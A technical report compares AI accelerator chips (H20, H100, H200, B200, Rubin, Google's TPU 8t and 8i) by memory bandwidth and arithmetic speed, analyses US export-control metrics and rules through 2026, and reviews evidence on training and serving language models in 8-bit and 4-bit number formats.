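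The power figures are the least settled. A footnote in the June datasheet uses an assumed figure of 1,800 watts per Rubin in one four-GPU configuration, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* covers an unconfirmed report of 2,300 watts. A chip's rating also excludes the power used by much of the server around it. NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* rates the B200 at up to 1,000 watts, but an NVIDIA server with eight of them draws up to 14,300 watts, or about 1,800 per GPU.

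From the H100 to the Rubin, BF16 speed rose fourfold, memory bandwidth nearly sixfold and FP8 speed nearly ninefold, while INT8 speed fell by seven-eighths. The drop came with the B300, an updated version of the B200 that performs about 190 trillion INT8 operations per second, compared with the B200's 4,500 trillion. A rule based on INT8 speed would now rank the Rubin below the H20.

### Arithmetic compared with bandwidth

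Decode reads many bytes per operation, so a chip for decode needs high memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed. The next table lists each chip's FLOP per byte, which is its arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. The last column gives the crossover batch for a dense model whose weights and arithmetic use the same format. Above that batch size, reading the weights is no longer the bottleneck.

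| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Crossover batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 37 | 74 | – | 37 |
| H200 | 206 | 412 | – | 206 |
| B200 | 281 | 563 | 1,125 | 281 |
| H100 | 295 | 591 | – | 295 |
| Rubin | 208 | 911 | 1,823 | 208 in BF16, 456 in FP8 or FP4 |
| TPU 8i | n.p. | n.p. | 1,174 | 294 |
| TPU 8t | n.p. | n.p. | 1,930 | 483 |

The H100 and H200 differ only in memory, so comparing them shows how memory affects performance. The H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth and 76% more capacity. NVIDIA reports that it runs Llama 2 70B 1.9 times as fast, which is more than bandwidth alone would explain. According to the footnotes, the test used a batch size of 8 on the H100 and 32 on the H200, so the larger capacity probably accounts for much of the gain. Compute-bound training would gain little from the extra memory, because the two chips have identical arithmetic units.

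The ratio doesn't cleanly separate training chips from inference chips. NVIDIA markets the Rubin heavily for serving agents, but its FP4 ratio is closer to that of Google's training chip than to that of Google's inference chip. An operator with enough users can fill the larger batches. In BF16, the Rubin's ratio is about the same as the H200's.

### Why Google split its line

Google announced the TPU 8t and TPU 8i together in April 2026. Until then, it had roughly alternated between designs for training and designs for inference, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a Google talk. Gupta and Mugazambi, both of Google Cloud, say the company made the change because the needs of pretraining, post-training (later stages, including reinforcement learning) and live serving have diverged.

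The two chips differ most visibly in memory. The TPU 8t has six stacks of HBM and the TPU 8i, the inference chip, has eight. The 8i therefore has a third more memory capacity and bandwidth than the 8t, although it can do a fifth less arithmetic. The 8t has 11.5% less memory bandwidth than its predecessor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. The 8i also has 384 megabytes of SRAM, three times as much as the 8t. SRAM is memory on the chip itself, much faster than HBM but far smaller. Google uses it to keep more of the KV cache close to the arithmetic units.

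The networks differ as well. The 8t uses a 3D torus, a grid in which the chips at opposite edges connect to each other. Data between the two most distant chips in an 8 × 8 × 16 grid has to travel half of each dimension:

8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops

A torus can connect 9,600 chips and works well when they mostly exchange data with their neighbours, as in training a dense model. But in a mixture-of-experts model, any chip may need to send a token to any other, and each hop adds delay. The 8i therefore uses a layout called Boardfly, which has more direct long-distance links and needs at most seven hops between any two of 1,024 chips. A separate circuit on the 8i combines results from different cores and chips, which shortens the wait at each decode step.

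A single chip could include all of these features, but some would go unused in every job while taking up silicon and part of the power budget. ServeTheHome reports that Google avoided a compromise design for this reason.

Both chips can nevertheless do either job, and the split between them is one of efficiency. Gupta and Mugazambi write that both support the full AI lifecycle, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the 8i as optimised for inference and reinforcement learning, which is a form of training. The page also announces a TPU 8i Max with double the compute and memory bandwidth of the 8i. On those figures, Google's largest inference chip would have 60% more FP4 compute than its training chip. The TPU 8tx, also new, has the "t" of the training line in its name but is meant mainly for confidential inference. Google lists all four chips as "coming soon", so these comparisons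 rest on announced figures.

### Other designs for inference

NVIDIA sells a more extreme inference chip, the Groq 3 LPU, alongside the Rubin. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*, it has 500 megabytes of SRAM, a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, and an FP8 speed of 1,200 trillion FLOP/s. At those speeds it can do only 8 FLOP for each byte it reads, so a batch of four requests would be enough to keep its arithmetic units fully used. But its memory is so small that holding a 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits would take 140 chips, before any space for the KV cache.

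A chip for prefill is quite different, because prefill is compute-bound. NVIDIA's Rubin CPX design replaces HBM with 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, a cheaper memory. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* puts its bandwidth at 2 terabytes per second, about a tenth of the regular Rubin's. An "inference chip" can therefore have very high or very low memory bandwidth.

The Chinese company Huawei divided the work differently when it announced its Ascend 950 chips in September 2025. Both versions have a planned FP8 speed of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, but they differ in memory bandwidth. The 950PR, with 1.6 terabytes per second, is for prefill, and the 950DT, with 4 terabytes per second, is for decode and training. Chip designers therefore do not agree on where the main boundary between these workloads lies.

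### Total processing performance

US export controls score chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, uses this calculation:

1. Take the chip's peak dense speed in one number format, in trillions of operations per second. A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations, as they do on specification sheets.
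2. Multiply the speed by the format's length in bits.
3. Repeat this for every format the chip supports and keep the highest result.

For an H200 in BF16, this gives 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. In FP8 the chip is twice as fast and each number is half as long, so the result is again 15,832. Multiplying by bit length is meant to keep the score the same whichever format the maker advertises, because circuits that perform one 16-bit operation can often perform two 8-bit ones.

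The scores separate when a maker speeds up one format more than the others:

| Chip | BF16 speed × 16 | FP8 speed × 8 | FP4 speed × 4 | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2,368 | – | 2,368 |
| H100 and H200 | 15,832 | 15,832 | – | 15,832 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 | 54,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

The B300 has the same BF16 and FP8 speeds as the B200, but its TPP is 50% higher because its dense FP4 speed is three times its FP8 speed, rather than twice as on the B200. How much this matters for training depends on whether developers can train well in FP4. The Rubin's FP8 speed is likewise more than twice its BF16 speed. For a developer who trains in BF16, the Rubin is 1.8 times as fast as the B200, although its TPP is 3.9 times as high.

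Taking the highest result across formats stops a designer from avoiding a limit by making a chip fast in a format that the rule doesn't count. It also means that a chip can exceed a limit because of its fast low-precision arithmetic, which is useful mainly for serving. The score counts only dense speed, so using NVIDIA's headline FP4 figure for the Rubin, a sparse 50,000 trillion operations per second, would wrongly give 200,000.

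Based on their FP4 speeds, Google's chips have TPP scores of at least 50,400 for the 8t and 40,400 for the 8i. The 8t, the training chip, scores higher because it can do more arithmetic per second. TPP doesn't account for memory or links between chips, so an H100 and an H200 have the same score.

### The H20: little arithmetic, plenty of bandwidth

NVIDIA designed the H20 around this gap. The US controls of October 2023 covered chips that scored 4,800 or more, and lower-scoring chips whose score was high for their silicon area. The area test was stricter for chips that scored 2,400 or more, and the H20 scores 2,368. The chip has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, but 19% more memory bandwidth, 20% more memory and the same link speed.

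The Monexus (2026) reports that an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found the H20 to be 20% faster than the H100 at inference. This is true for some inference but badly wrong for the rest. The comparison below applies the earlier step-time estimate to the 70-billion-parameter model running on an eight-chip server of each type, with weights and arithmetic in FP8. All figures are upper limits on real speed.

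| Job | H100 server | H20 server |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of one 1,000-token prompt | 9 ms | 59 ms |
| Decode, 32 conversations of 1,300 tokens | 10,300 tokens/s | 12,200 tokens/s |
| Decode, 295 conversations of 1,300 tokens | 40,400 tokens/s | 13,800 tokens/s |
| Decode, 13 conversations of 128,000 tokens | 570 tokens/s | 680 tokens/s |

The H20 has 19% more memory bandwidth than the H100, so it is 19% faster when memory is the bottleneck, as it is with small batches and long contexts. In a busy service with short conversations, the H100 produces almost three times as many tokens and processes prompts nearly seven times as fast. Reasoning models and agents tend to produce long contexts and long answers, so demand has shifted towards the work that the H20 does well.

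US policy on NVIDIA's H20 chip changed several times in 2025. In the spring, the Trump administration reportedly shelved planned restrictions after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge*. The Commerce Department then blocked H20 sales, but later let them resume (Phenomenal World, 2025). City Journal, which opposed the resumption, dates the approval to August.

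The administration later also approved sales of the H200, but declined to allow the B30A, a version of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell design made for China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that the H200 has over six times the H20's processing power. One could defend approving the H20 because it was a poor training chip, but that defence does not apply to the H200, which has the same arithmetic units as the H100.

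### The January 2026 rule

BIS wrote the H200 decision into regulation on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Officials had previously started from a presumption that they would deny a licence. They now review an application case by case if the chip has both

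- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

DRAM is the memory used in both HBM and GDDR. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H100 and H20 are also below both limits, while the B200, the Rubin and Google's two TPUs are above both. The TPU 8t exceeds the bandwidth limit by only 28 gigabytes per second.

The bandwidth limit closes part of the gap that the H20 exposed, because a maker can no longer reduce a chip's arithmetic performance, add unlimited memory bandwidth and still qualify for the easier review. But the limit is 35% above the H200's bandwidth and 63% above the H20's, which leaves considerable room for inference chips.

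The definition also counts only DRAM bandwidth. A Groq 3 LPU reportedly has a TPP of 9,600 and 150 terabytes per second of bandwidth, all from SRAM. A chip built for fast decode could therefore meet both limits with more than 20 times the permitted bandwidth. The rule's summary restricts the policy to chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026, so newer designs may be excluded anyway.

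Exporters must also report a chip's link bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, but the rule does not limit them. Large training runs depend heavily on link bandwidth, so a rule aimed specifically at training might have capped it.

To qualify, the exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them. For each product, the total TPP shipped to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of the total shipped to American customers, which in practice means at most half as many chips. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the declared specifications. These tests would resolve discrepancies like the one between NVIDIA's two Rubin documents, at least for chips that qualify.

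The volume cap matters because TPP applies to one chip at a time. If American customers had bought a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 500,000 would complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about six days. No plausible limit on each chip's speed would prevent this without a limit on the number of chips.

The remaining conditions concern how the chips are used. They cannot go to military or weapons-related users, and the buyer must screen customers who would use them remotely. The exporter must list any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, or who have parent companies there. BIS requires the receiving facility to manage cloud access for both training and inference. One clause applies only to training and bars cloud providers from transferring model weights trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without permission.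 A laboratory can verify a chip's TPP before export, but checking compliance with that clause would require information from inside the data centre after delivery.

BIS reviews applications that meet all these conditions individually and can still refuse them. The presumption of denial remains for chips re-exported from other countries and for sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS expected to receive about 100 more licence applications a year because of the change.

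### Later in 2026: from shipments to remote access

A Chinese company can also use chips without importing them, by renting them in another country's data centre. Congress was already considering limits on such access when the January rule appeared. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argued that reopening H200 sales while discussing restrictions on cloud access sent mixed signals about US goals.

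On 31 May, BIS stated that sales of advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent need a licence, wherever that company is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let Chinese firms buy NVIDIA's Blackwell chips without licences, though Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap had existed. The January rule had already set a presumption of denial for licences to sell to such subsidiaries, but it has no effect when a seller believes no licence is needed and so doesn't apply for one.

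A larger change came in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim final rule, one that takes effect before the agency settles its final form. Its stated aim was to bring the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November. A client note from a law firm, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes three main changes for chip sales and data centres:

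- Advanced chips need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is there.
- Licence requirements return for three groups of countries that had them before, including the embargoed ones.
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand join the countries that need licences, because BIS sees a risk that chips sent there will be diverted. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter has to report the sales.

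Johnson (2026) likewise writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule brings much closer scrutiny to third-party data centres. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had used for years.

The November rule requires different evidence from the earlier ones. TPP determines which chips count as advanced, but the remote-access test also depends on who the customers are and how much computing they receive. A regulator would have to get that information from the cloud provider's records, because chip specification sheets don't include it.

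### Arguments over leniency for inference chips

Supporters of leniency argue that export controls were meant only to stop China from building its own frontier models, and that chips for running models fall outside that purpose. In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht calls the H20 a chip "for deployment, not development" and says that a country with only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model. On this view, banning inference chips also sends China the damaging message that the United States wants to restrain the Chinese economy in general.

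A buyer can make up for slow chips by purchasing more of them, which weakens the claim about training. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* warned of pending exports of over 1.3 million H20s, which together would match the arithmetic speed of about 194,000 H100s. If a single developer could connect them all and reach 40% utilisation, they would finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 15 days. But several companies had ordered the chips, and such a cluster would be hard to build. Its chips would also draw nearly four times as much power as the equivalent H100s. The H20's low TPP therefore makes training more expensive and difficult but does not rule it out. The institute adds that Tencent had installed H20s at a site where a large model was trained, and considers this a probable violation of the export rules.

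Opponents also dispute that inference matters less than training. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that reasoning models, agents and automated AI research all turn inference capacity into more capable AI. China's computing is spread over many sites, which hinders large training runs much more than inference, since each site can serve its own copies of a model. AI Frontiers makes a similar point about reasoning models, which do more of their computing while answering. Reinforcement learning adds to the case for inference's importance because it uses much of its computing to generate answers. The H20 is well suited to that work when the answers are long, and Google markets its inference chip for reinforcement learning.

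The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about aims. If the only aim is to slow pretraining, a cap on TPP and a limit on the number of chips achieve most of it, and memory bandwidth can stay largely unrestricted. A rule that also aims to limit how many agents a country can run or how much reinforcement learning it can do has to cover bandwidth too, and treating inference chips leniently would defeat its purpose.

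Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip controls alone are unlikely to achieve either aim, because algorithms are becoming more efficient, enforcement has gaps and a grey market is growing. It recommends several layers of control, which could include thresholds on the computing used to train powerful models and separate restrictions on access to inference. Such a system would rely less on classifying chips, but governments would need to measure how much computing a developer had used and identify who was using the finished model.

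## Experiments with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

A chip's TPP counts two 8-bit operations as equal to one 16-bit operation. For training, that is reasonable only if developers can train equally good models with fewer bits. The best evidence comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers run the same job twice, change only the number format and compare the results. These experiments also matter to inspectors, who could tell training from inference by a job's number format if training needed 16-bit numbers and inference did not.

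### Why training is more sensitive to rounding

A rounding error during inference affects only one answer, because the stored weights don't change. During training, each update starts from the weights the last one produced, so an error in them carries over into hundreds of thousands of later updates.

FP16 represents small gradients least accurately. It keeps its full precision only down to about 6 × 10⁻⁵, and much smaller gradients become zero. Updates can also be too small to change a 16-bit weight, so mixed-precision training keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights.

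Rounding errors that always point in the same direction do more damage than random ones, which mostly cancel out. Suppose a weight receives a gradient of 0.1 at every update and the software rounds it to FP4, whose nearest values are 0 and 0.5. Ordinary rounding gives 0 each time, so after 1,000 updates the weight has not moved, although the unrounded gradients add up to 100.

Mistakes are also easier to undo in serving than in training. An operator can test a rounded model before release and go back to the original if it does badly, but a developer may need weeks of training to find out that a number format does not work.

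### From FP16 to BF16

Early 16-bit training used FP16 and relied on loss scaling to keep small gradients from rounding to zero. The software multiplies the loss by a large factor, say 1,024, before the backward pass. This makes every gradient 1,024 times larger, so most of them no longer round to zero. The software then divides the gradients by the same factor before updating the weights. It lowers the factor as soon as a gradient exceeds FP16's maximum, and raises it after a number of updates without an overflow.

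On a large cluster, all the chips have to check for such overflows together before every update. BF16's wider range makes the whole procedure unnecessary. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how BF16 became the standard once Google's TPUs and then NVIDIA's GPUs supported it. But BF16 has three fewer bits of precision than FP16, which later caused problems in reinforcement learning.

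### FP8 training in DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the arithmetic in training DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no earlier open large model had been trained with FP8, although NVIDIA's software had supported the format for some time.

The largest value the E4M3 format can represent is 448, so the software divides numbers by a scale factor before rounding them. If a whole table of numbers shares one factor, a single very large value makes that factor large, and the smallest numbers round to zero. DeepSeek used a separate factor for each group of 128 activations and each 128 × 128 block of weights, so an unusually large value affects only its own group. This finer scaling also made E4M3 usable in the backward pass, where earlier methods had used E5M2 for its wider range.

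Adding up the products caused a separate problem. Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is the sum of thousands of products, and the FP8 units in NVIDIA's Hopper chips, such as the H100, keep the running total to about 14 bits. A total near 1,000 can then change only in steps of about 0.06, so adding a much smaller product leaves it unchanged. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the partial totals into FP32 after every four matrix instructions.

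DeepSeek used BF16 or FP32 instead of FP8 for the embeddings (the lists of numbers that first represent each token), the output layer, the routing network, the normalisation steps and attention. It also kept the master weights and gradients in higher precision.

Before training DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 on models of 16 and 230 billion parameters and found a relative loss of accuracy below 0.25%. It did not train a BF16 version of DeepSeek-V3 for comparison, so the evidence for the full-size model comes from tests on these smaller models.

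*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that DeepSeek would not have needed to write its own low-level code if earlier FP8 methods had been stable enough to save money. The paper calls for rigorous tests of whether each new FP8 method matches BF16.

The engineering has since become easier, because NVIDIA's Blackwell chips apply scale factors to small blocks of numbers in hardware. PyTorch, the organisation behind a widely used AI software library, worked with the cloud company Nebius to test MXFP8, a format that uses such blocks, on 256 B200 GPUs. Over 1,500 updates, a 16-billion-parameter model learned as well in MXFP8 as in BF16. On the full 671-billion-parameter design, MXFP8 increased training speed by only 7% after the engineers had already improved communication between chips.

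### How training in NVFP4 works

FP4 can represent only 15 distinct values, so it relies far more on scale factors than wider formats do. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes NVIDIA's 4-bit format and a method for training with it.

NVFP4 divides numbers into blocks of 16. Each block has its own scale factor in E4M3, and the whole table has another in FP32 that keeps the block factors within E4M3's range. Including its share of the block's scale factor, each number takes 4.5 bits. The rival industry format, MXFP4, uses blocks of 32 and takes 4.25 bits per number, but its scale factors can only be powers of two.

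If the largest value in a block is 9, the ideal scale factor is 1.5, because the largest value FP4 can represent is 6. NVFP4 can store 1.5 exactly, so the 9 is recovered as 9. MXFP4 has to round the factor up to 2, so the 9 is scaled to 4.5, rounded to 4 and recovered as 8.

NVFP4 still loses small values that share a block with a large one. In this block, anything below 0.375 becomes zero. NVIDIA reduces this loss with a random Hadamard transform, which multiplies each group of 16 numbers by a matrix of positive and negative numbers so that each result mixes all 16. An 8 and fifteen zeros, for example, become sixteen values of 2 or −2. The software applies the same transform to both inputs of a multiplication, so the two transforms cancel out. NVIDIA uses the transform only when computing the gradients of the weights, because it saw no measurable benefit elsewhere.

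The method also uses stochastic rounding instead of ordinary rounding for gradients. A gradient of 0.1 becomes 0.5 one time in five and 0 the rest of the time, so the rounded values average 0.1 and the weight moves as it should. The method keeps ordinary rounding in the forward pass, where the extra noise does more harm than good.

The backward pass also causes a difficulty because it uses each table of weights with its rows and columns swapped. If the blocks run along the rows, the forward and backward passes group the weights differently and round them to different values. The gradients are then computed for a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction. Square blocks of 16 × 16 weights avoid this.

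Finally, some of the linear layers, which do most of the model's multiplication, stay in BF16. In NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model, these were the linear layers in the first two and last eight of 62 blocks, or 16% of the total. When NVIDIA put every linear layer in FP4, training diverged, meaning that the loss began to rise instead of falling. Attention, embeddings and normalisation also stay in BF16 or FP32, and the master weights, accumulated gradients and optimiser's running averages stay in FP32. "4-bit training" therefore uses 4-bit numbers for most of the multiplications, but most of what is held in memory is in higher precision.

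NVIDIA tested the method by taking a model already trained on 3.43 trillion tokens and removing one technique at a time. Removing any one of them made the loss worse, but training remained stable with only the last four blocks in BF16.

### Results of 4-bit training

For its main test, NVIDIA trained the 12-billion-parameter model twice on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The NVFP4 loss was less than 1% higher than the FP8 loss for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%.

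Scores on other tests differed more. The NVFP4 model scored 92.3% against 89.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 56.7% against 59.5% on coding. With only one run per format, differences of this size could be due to chance, and a real loss of about a point could go undetected.

NVIDIA also compared NVFP4 and MXFP4 with BF16 by training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. The loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 and 2.5% higher with MXFP4 than with BF16. MXFP4 needed 1.36 trillion tokens to match the NVFP4 loss, which is 36% more tokens and, by the 6N rule, 36% more operations. Two models with the same loss can therefore have different training FLOP solely because of their number format.

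*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best features of several methods and compared the result with BF16 in training runs of up to 1 trillion tokens. The combined method's final loss was less than 1.2% above BF16's for a dense 8-billion-parameter model and less than 0.81% above it for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. With NVIDIA's 2025 method, these gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points larger. In a smaller test, *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reduced the gap for a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 0.94% to 0.59% by adding a correction for outliers.

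*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest NVFP4 training run that NVIDIA knew of in June 2026. NVIDIA trained a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens, which took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6N rule. Repeating the whole run in BF16 for comparison would have been very expensive, so NVIDIA copied the model at three points, switched the copies to BF16 and trained each on another 74 billion tokens. The loss in NVFP4 was on average less than 0.4% higher than in BF16. This probably understates how much 4-bit training raises the loss, because the copies started from weights trained in 4-bit, and two of the three gaps were slightly wider at the end than at the start.

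| NVFP4 run | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* | 1.3 billion | 60 billion | BF16 | 0.59% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | just over 1.5% |
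| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | short BF16 branches | under 0.4% |

The Nemotron 3 Ultra run diverged twice. The first divergence, at around 8 trillion tokens, was caused by 16-bit numbers, not 4-bit ones. To reduce network traffic, NVIDIA had begun accumulating the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. Two auxiliary parts of the model also send gradients to that layer, each with a weight of only 0.05, and BF16 rounded their contributions away. Training recovered after NVIDIA went back to an earlier copy of the model and restored FP32.

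NVIDIA never found the cause of the second divergence, at around 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 did not prevent it, so continued use of 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the cause, though the weights had already been trained in 4-bit for 16 trillion tokens. NVIDIA avoided the problem by returning to the 15-trillion-token point and starting early on the final phase, in which updates become steadily smaller. It also shortened the planned run to 20 trillion tokens.

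Agrusa and colleagues saw a clearer failure when they used NVFP4 in every linear layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. Even with their best method, the model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. Weaker methods often looked better at first, and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. A short test can therefore rule out a 4-bit method that fails immediately, but it cannot show that a method is safe for a long run.

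Some designs may not need high-precision layers. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports training on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without exempting the first or last layers, before switching to BF16 for the rest of a 6-trillion-token schedule. The model is smaller than the one that diverged and has a different architecture, and either difference could explain its stability.

The gain in speed is much smaller than chip specifications suggest. A B200 multiplies four times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, but training Dory1.0-4B was only about 20% faster overall. *Quartet II* (2026) reports 52,000 tokens per second in NVFP4 against 28,000 in BF16 on a single RTX 5090, a consumer GPU. It calls its speed-ups on a server with eight B200s "disappointingly small" compared with the theoretical fourfold gain. Faster FP4 units do not reduce the time spent on attention, communication and rounding.

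This partly answers the question that the B300's extra FP4 speed raised for export controls. Developers can now train with that speed, but they would probably gain far less than the 50% it adds to the chip's TPP.

### Serving in 8 and 4 bits

Operators can reduce the precision of a model's weights alone or of both its weights and its activations. With weight-only quantisation, the chip stores weights in, for example, 4 bits and converts them back to 16 bits before multiplying. This speeds up memory-bound decode, but the arithmetic is no faster. If the activations are also in 8 or 4 bits, the chip can use its faster FP8 or FP4 units, which speeds up prefill and large batches too.

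Activations are harder to round than weights. The weights are fixed, so an operator can work out in advance how best to round them. NVIDIA needed 45 minutes on 16 GPUs to do this for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Activations differ with every request, so the software has to round them as they appear.

Some layers also lose more accuracy from rounding than others, so developers mix formats within a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a release with 4-bit weights and activations in the experts of a mixture-of-experts model and BF16 everywhere else. Although NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra in NVFP4, it had to quantise the finished model again to serve it, with most experts in NVFP4, some other layers and the KV cache in FP8, and attention in BF16. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, by contrast, come with MXFP4 weights from the start.

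Careful mixtures of number formats lose little accuracy on most tests. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the 4-bit version of a 120-billion-parameter model kept a median of 99.62% of the BF16 original's accuracy across 36 benchmarks. NVIDIA had given the 4-bit version extra training to imitate the original. A median can also stay high despite large losses on a few tests.

NVIDIA varied the average precision of a partly trained version of Nemotron 3 Ultra from 4.85 to 7.19 bits per weight to see which abilities suffered. Scores for coding, science and following instructions hardly changed, but long-context reasoning fell from 65.0% at 7.19 bits to 64.7% at 5.03 and 62.3% at 4.85. The method of choosing scale factors mattered more than a small change in the number of bits. At 4.85 bits, one method kept 98.3% of the BF16 accuracy on six tests, while another kept only 84.7%.

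Reasoning models could be more vulnerable because they write long answers, and each token depends on those before it. *ReSET* (2026) gives this build-up of errors as a reason why FP4 remains difficult for them. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) tested two weight-only methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on a Qwen model with five sets of mathematics, science and coding problems:

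| Weights | Average score | AIME score | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 63.5% | 45.6% | – |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 65.2% | 45.6% | +7% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 62.2% | 43.3% | +3% |
| 3-bit, GPTQ | 56.0% | 30.0% | +22% |
| 3-bit, AWQ | 57.3% | 30.0% | +22% |

Quantizing to 4 bits made little difference to scores on average, and the GPTQ model's slightly higher score is probably noise. Quantizing to 3 bits cut the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by a third. The 3-bit models also wrote longer answers, which cancels part of the saving from reading fewer bytes per token.

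Quantising the KV cache is a separate choice, and it matters most for long contexts. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports that one model scored 44% on 100 long-context problems with a BF16 cache, 31% with FP8 and 29% with a carefully designed 4-bit cache. A different model, trained for long contexts, stayed within 1.5 points of its BF16 score at 120,000 tokens with the same 4-bit cache. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) also found only small losses, averaging less than half a point across long-context and reasoning tests. The loss of accuracy from quantising the cache therefore seems to depend heavily on the model.

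Accuracy with a 4-bit cache also depends on protecting a few sensitive numbers. In vLLM, a popular serving program, the standard 4-bit cache reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a mathematics test from 71.2% to 65.9%, even with the first layer kept in BF16. A version with more protection, including higher precision for the first few tokens, scored 72.0%.

There is less recent evidence on INT8, and much of it concerns models that replace most of their attention layers with Mamba layers, which keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing KV cache. In NVIDIA's tests on Nemotron 3 Super, storing that summary in INT8 largely preserved accuracy, while FP8 reduced it. Both formats use 8 bits per number, but INT8 uses none for an exponent, so it records these values more precisely. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) found that INT8 storage changed typical answer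 length by at most 5.5%, in no consistent direction.

Comparisons between separate publications need caution because serving software can affect results more than number format does. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a study in which the same model, run at the same precision on the same hardware, gave GSM8K scores that differed by up to 16.6 points across five serving programs.

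### Rounding mismatch in reinforcement-learning training

Reinforcement learning combines training and inference in one job. One program generates the answers and another computes the updates. Both hold the same weights, but their optimised code does the arithmetic in a different way and so rounds differently. Such differences easily change the output. Verma replaced only the component that computes attention within one serving program and got different text for 39 to 55% of prompts.

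The updates are only correct if the answers come from the model that the software is adjusting. Developers can compensate by giving each answer a weight:

weight = (answer's probability in the updating copy) / (answer's probability in the generating copy)

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences multiply. If each token were 0.1% more likely in one copy than in the other, the weight would be about 2.7 for a 1,000-token answer and about 22,000 for a 10,000-token answer. Real differences go in both directions and partly cancel, but long answers can still have extreme weights.

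Qi and colleagues traced the problem to BF16. FP16 has three more mantissa bits than BF16, so its values are eight times closer together. Small differences in the code are therefore less likely to change the result. They found that the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller with FP16. FP16's narrow range is less of a problem at this stage, because pretraining has already settled the typical size of the model's numbers.

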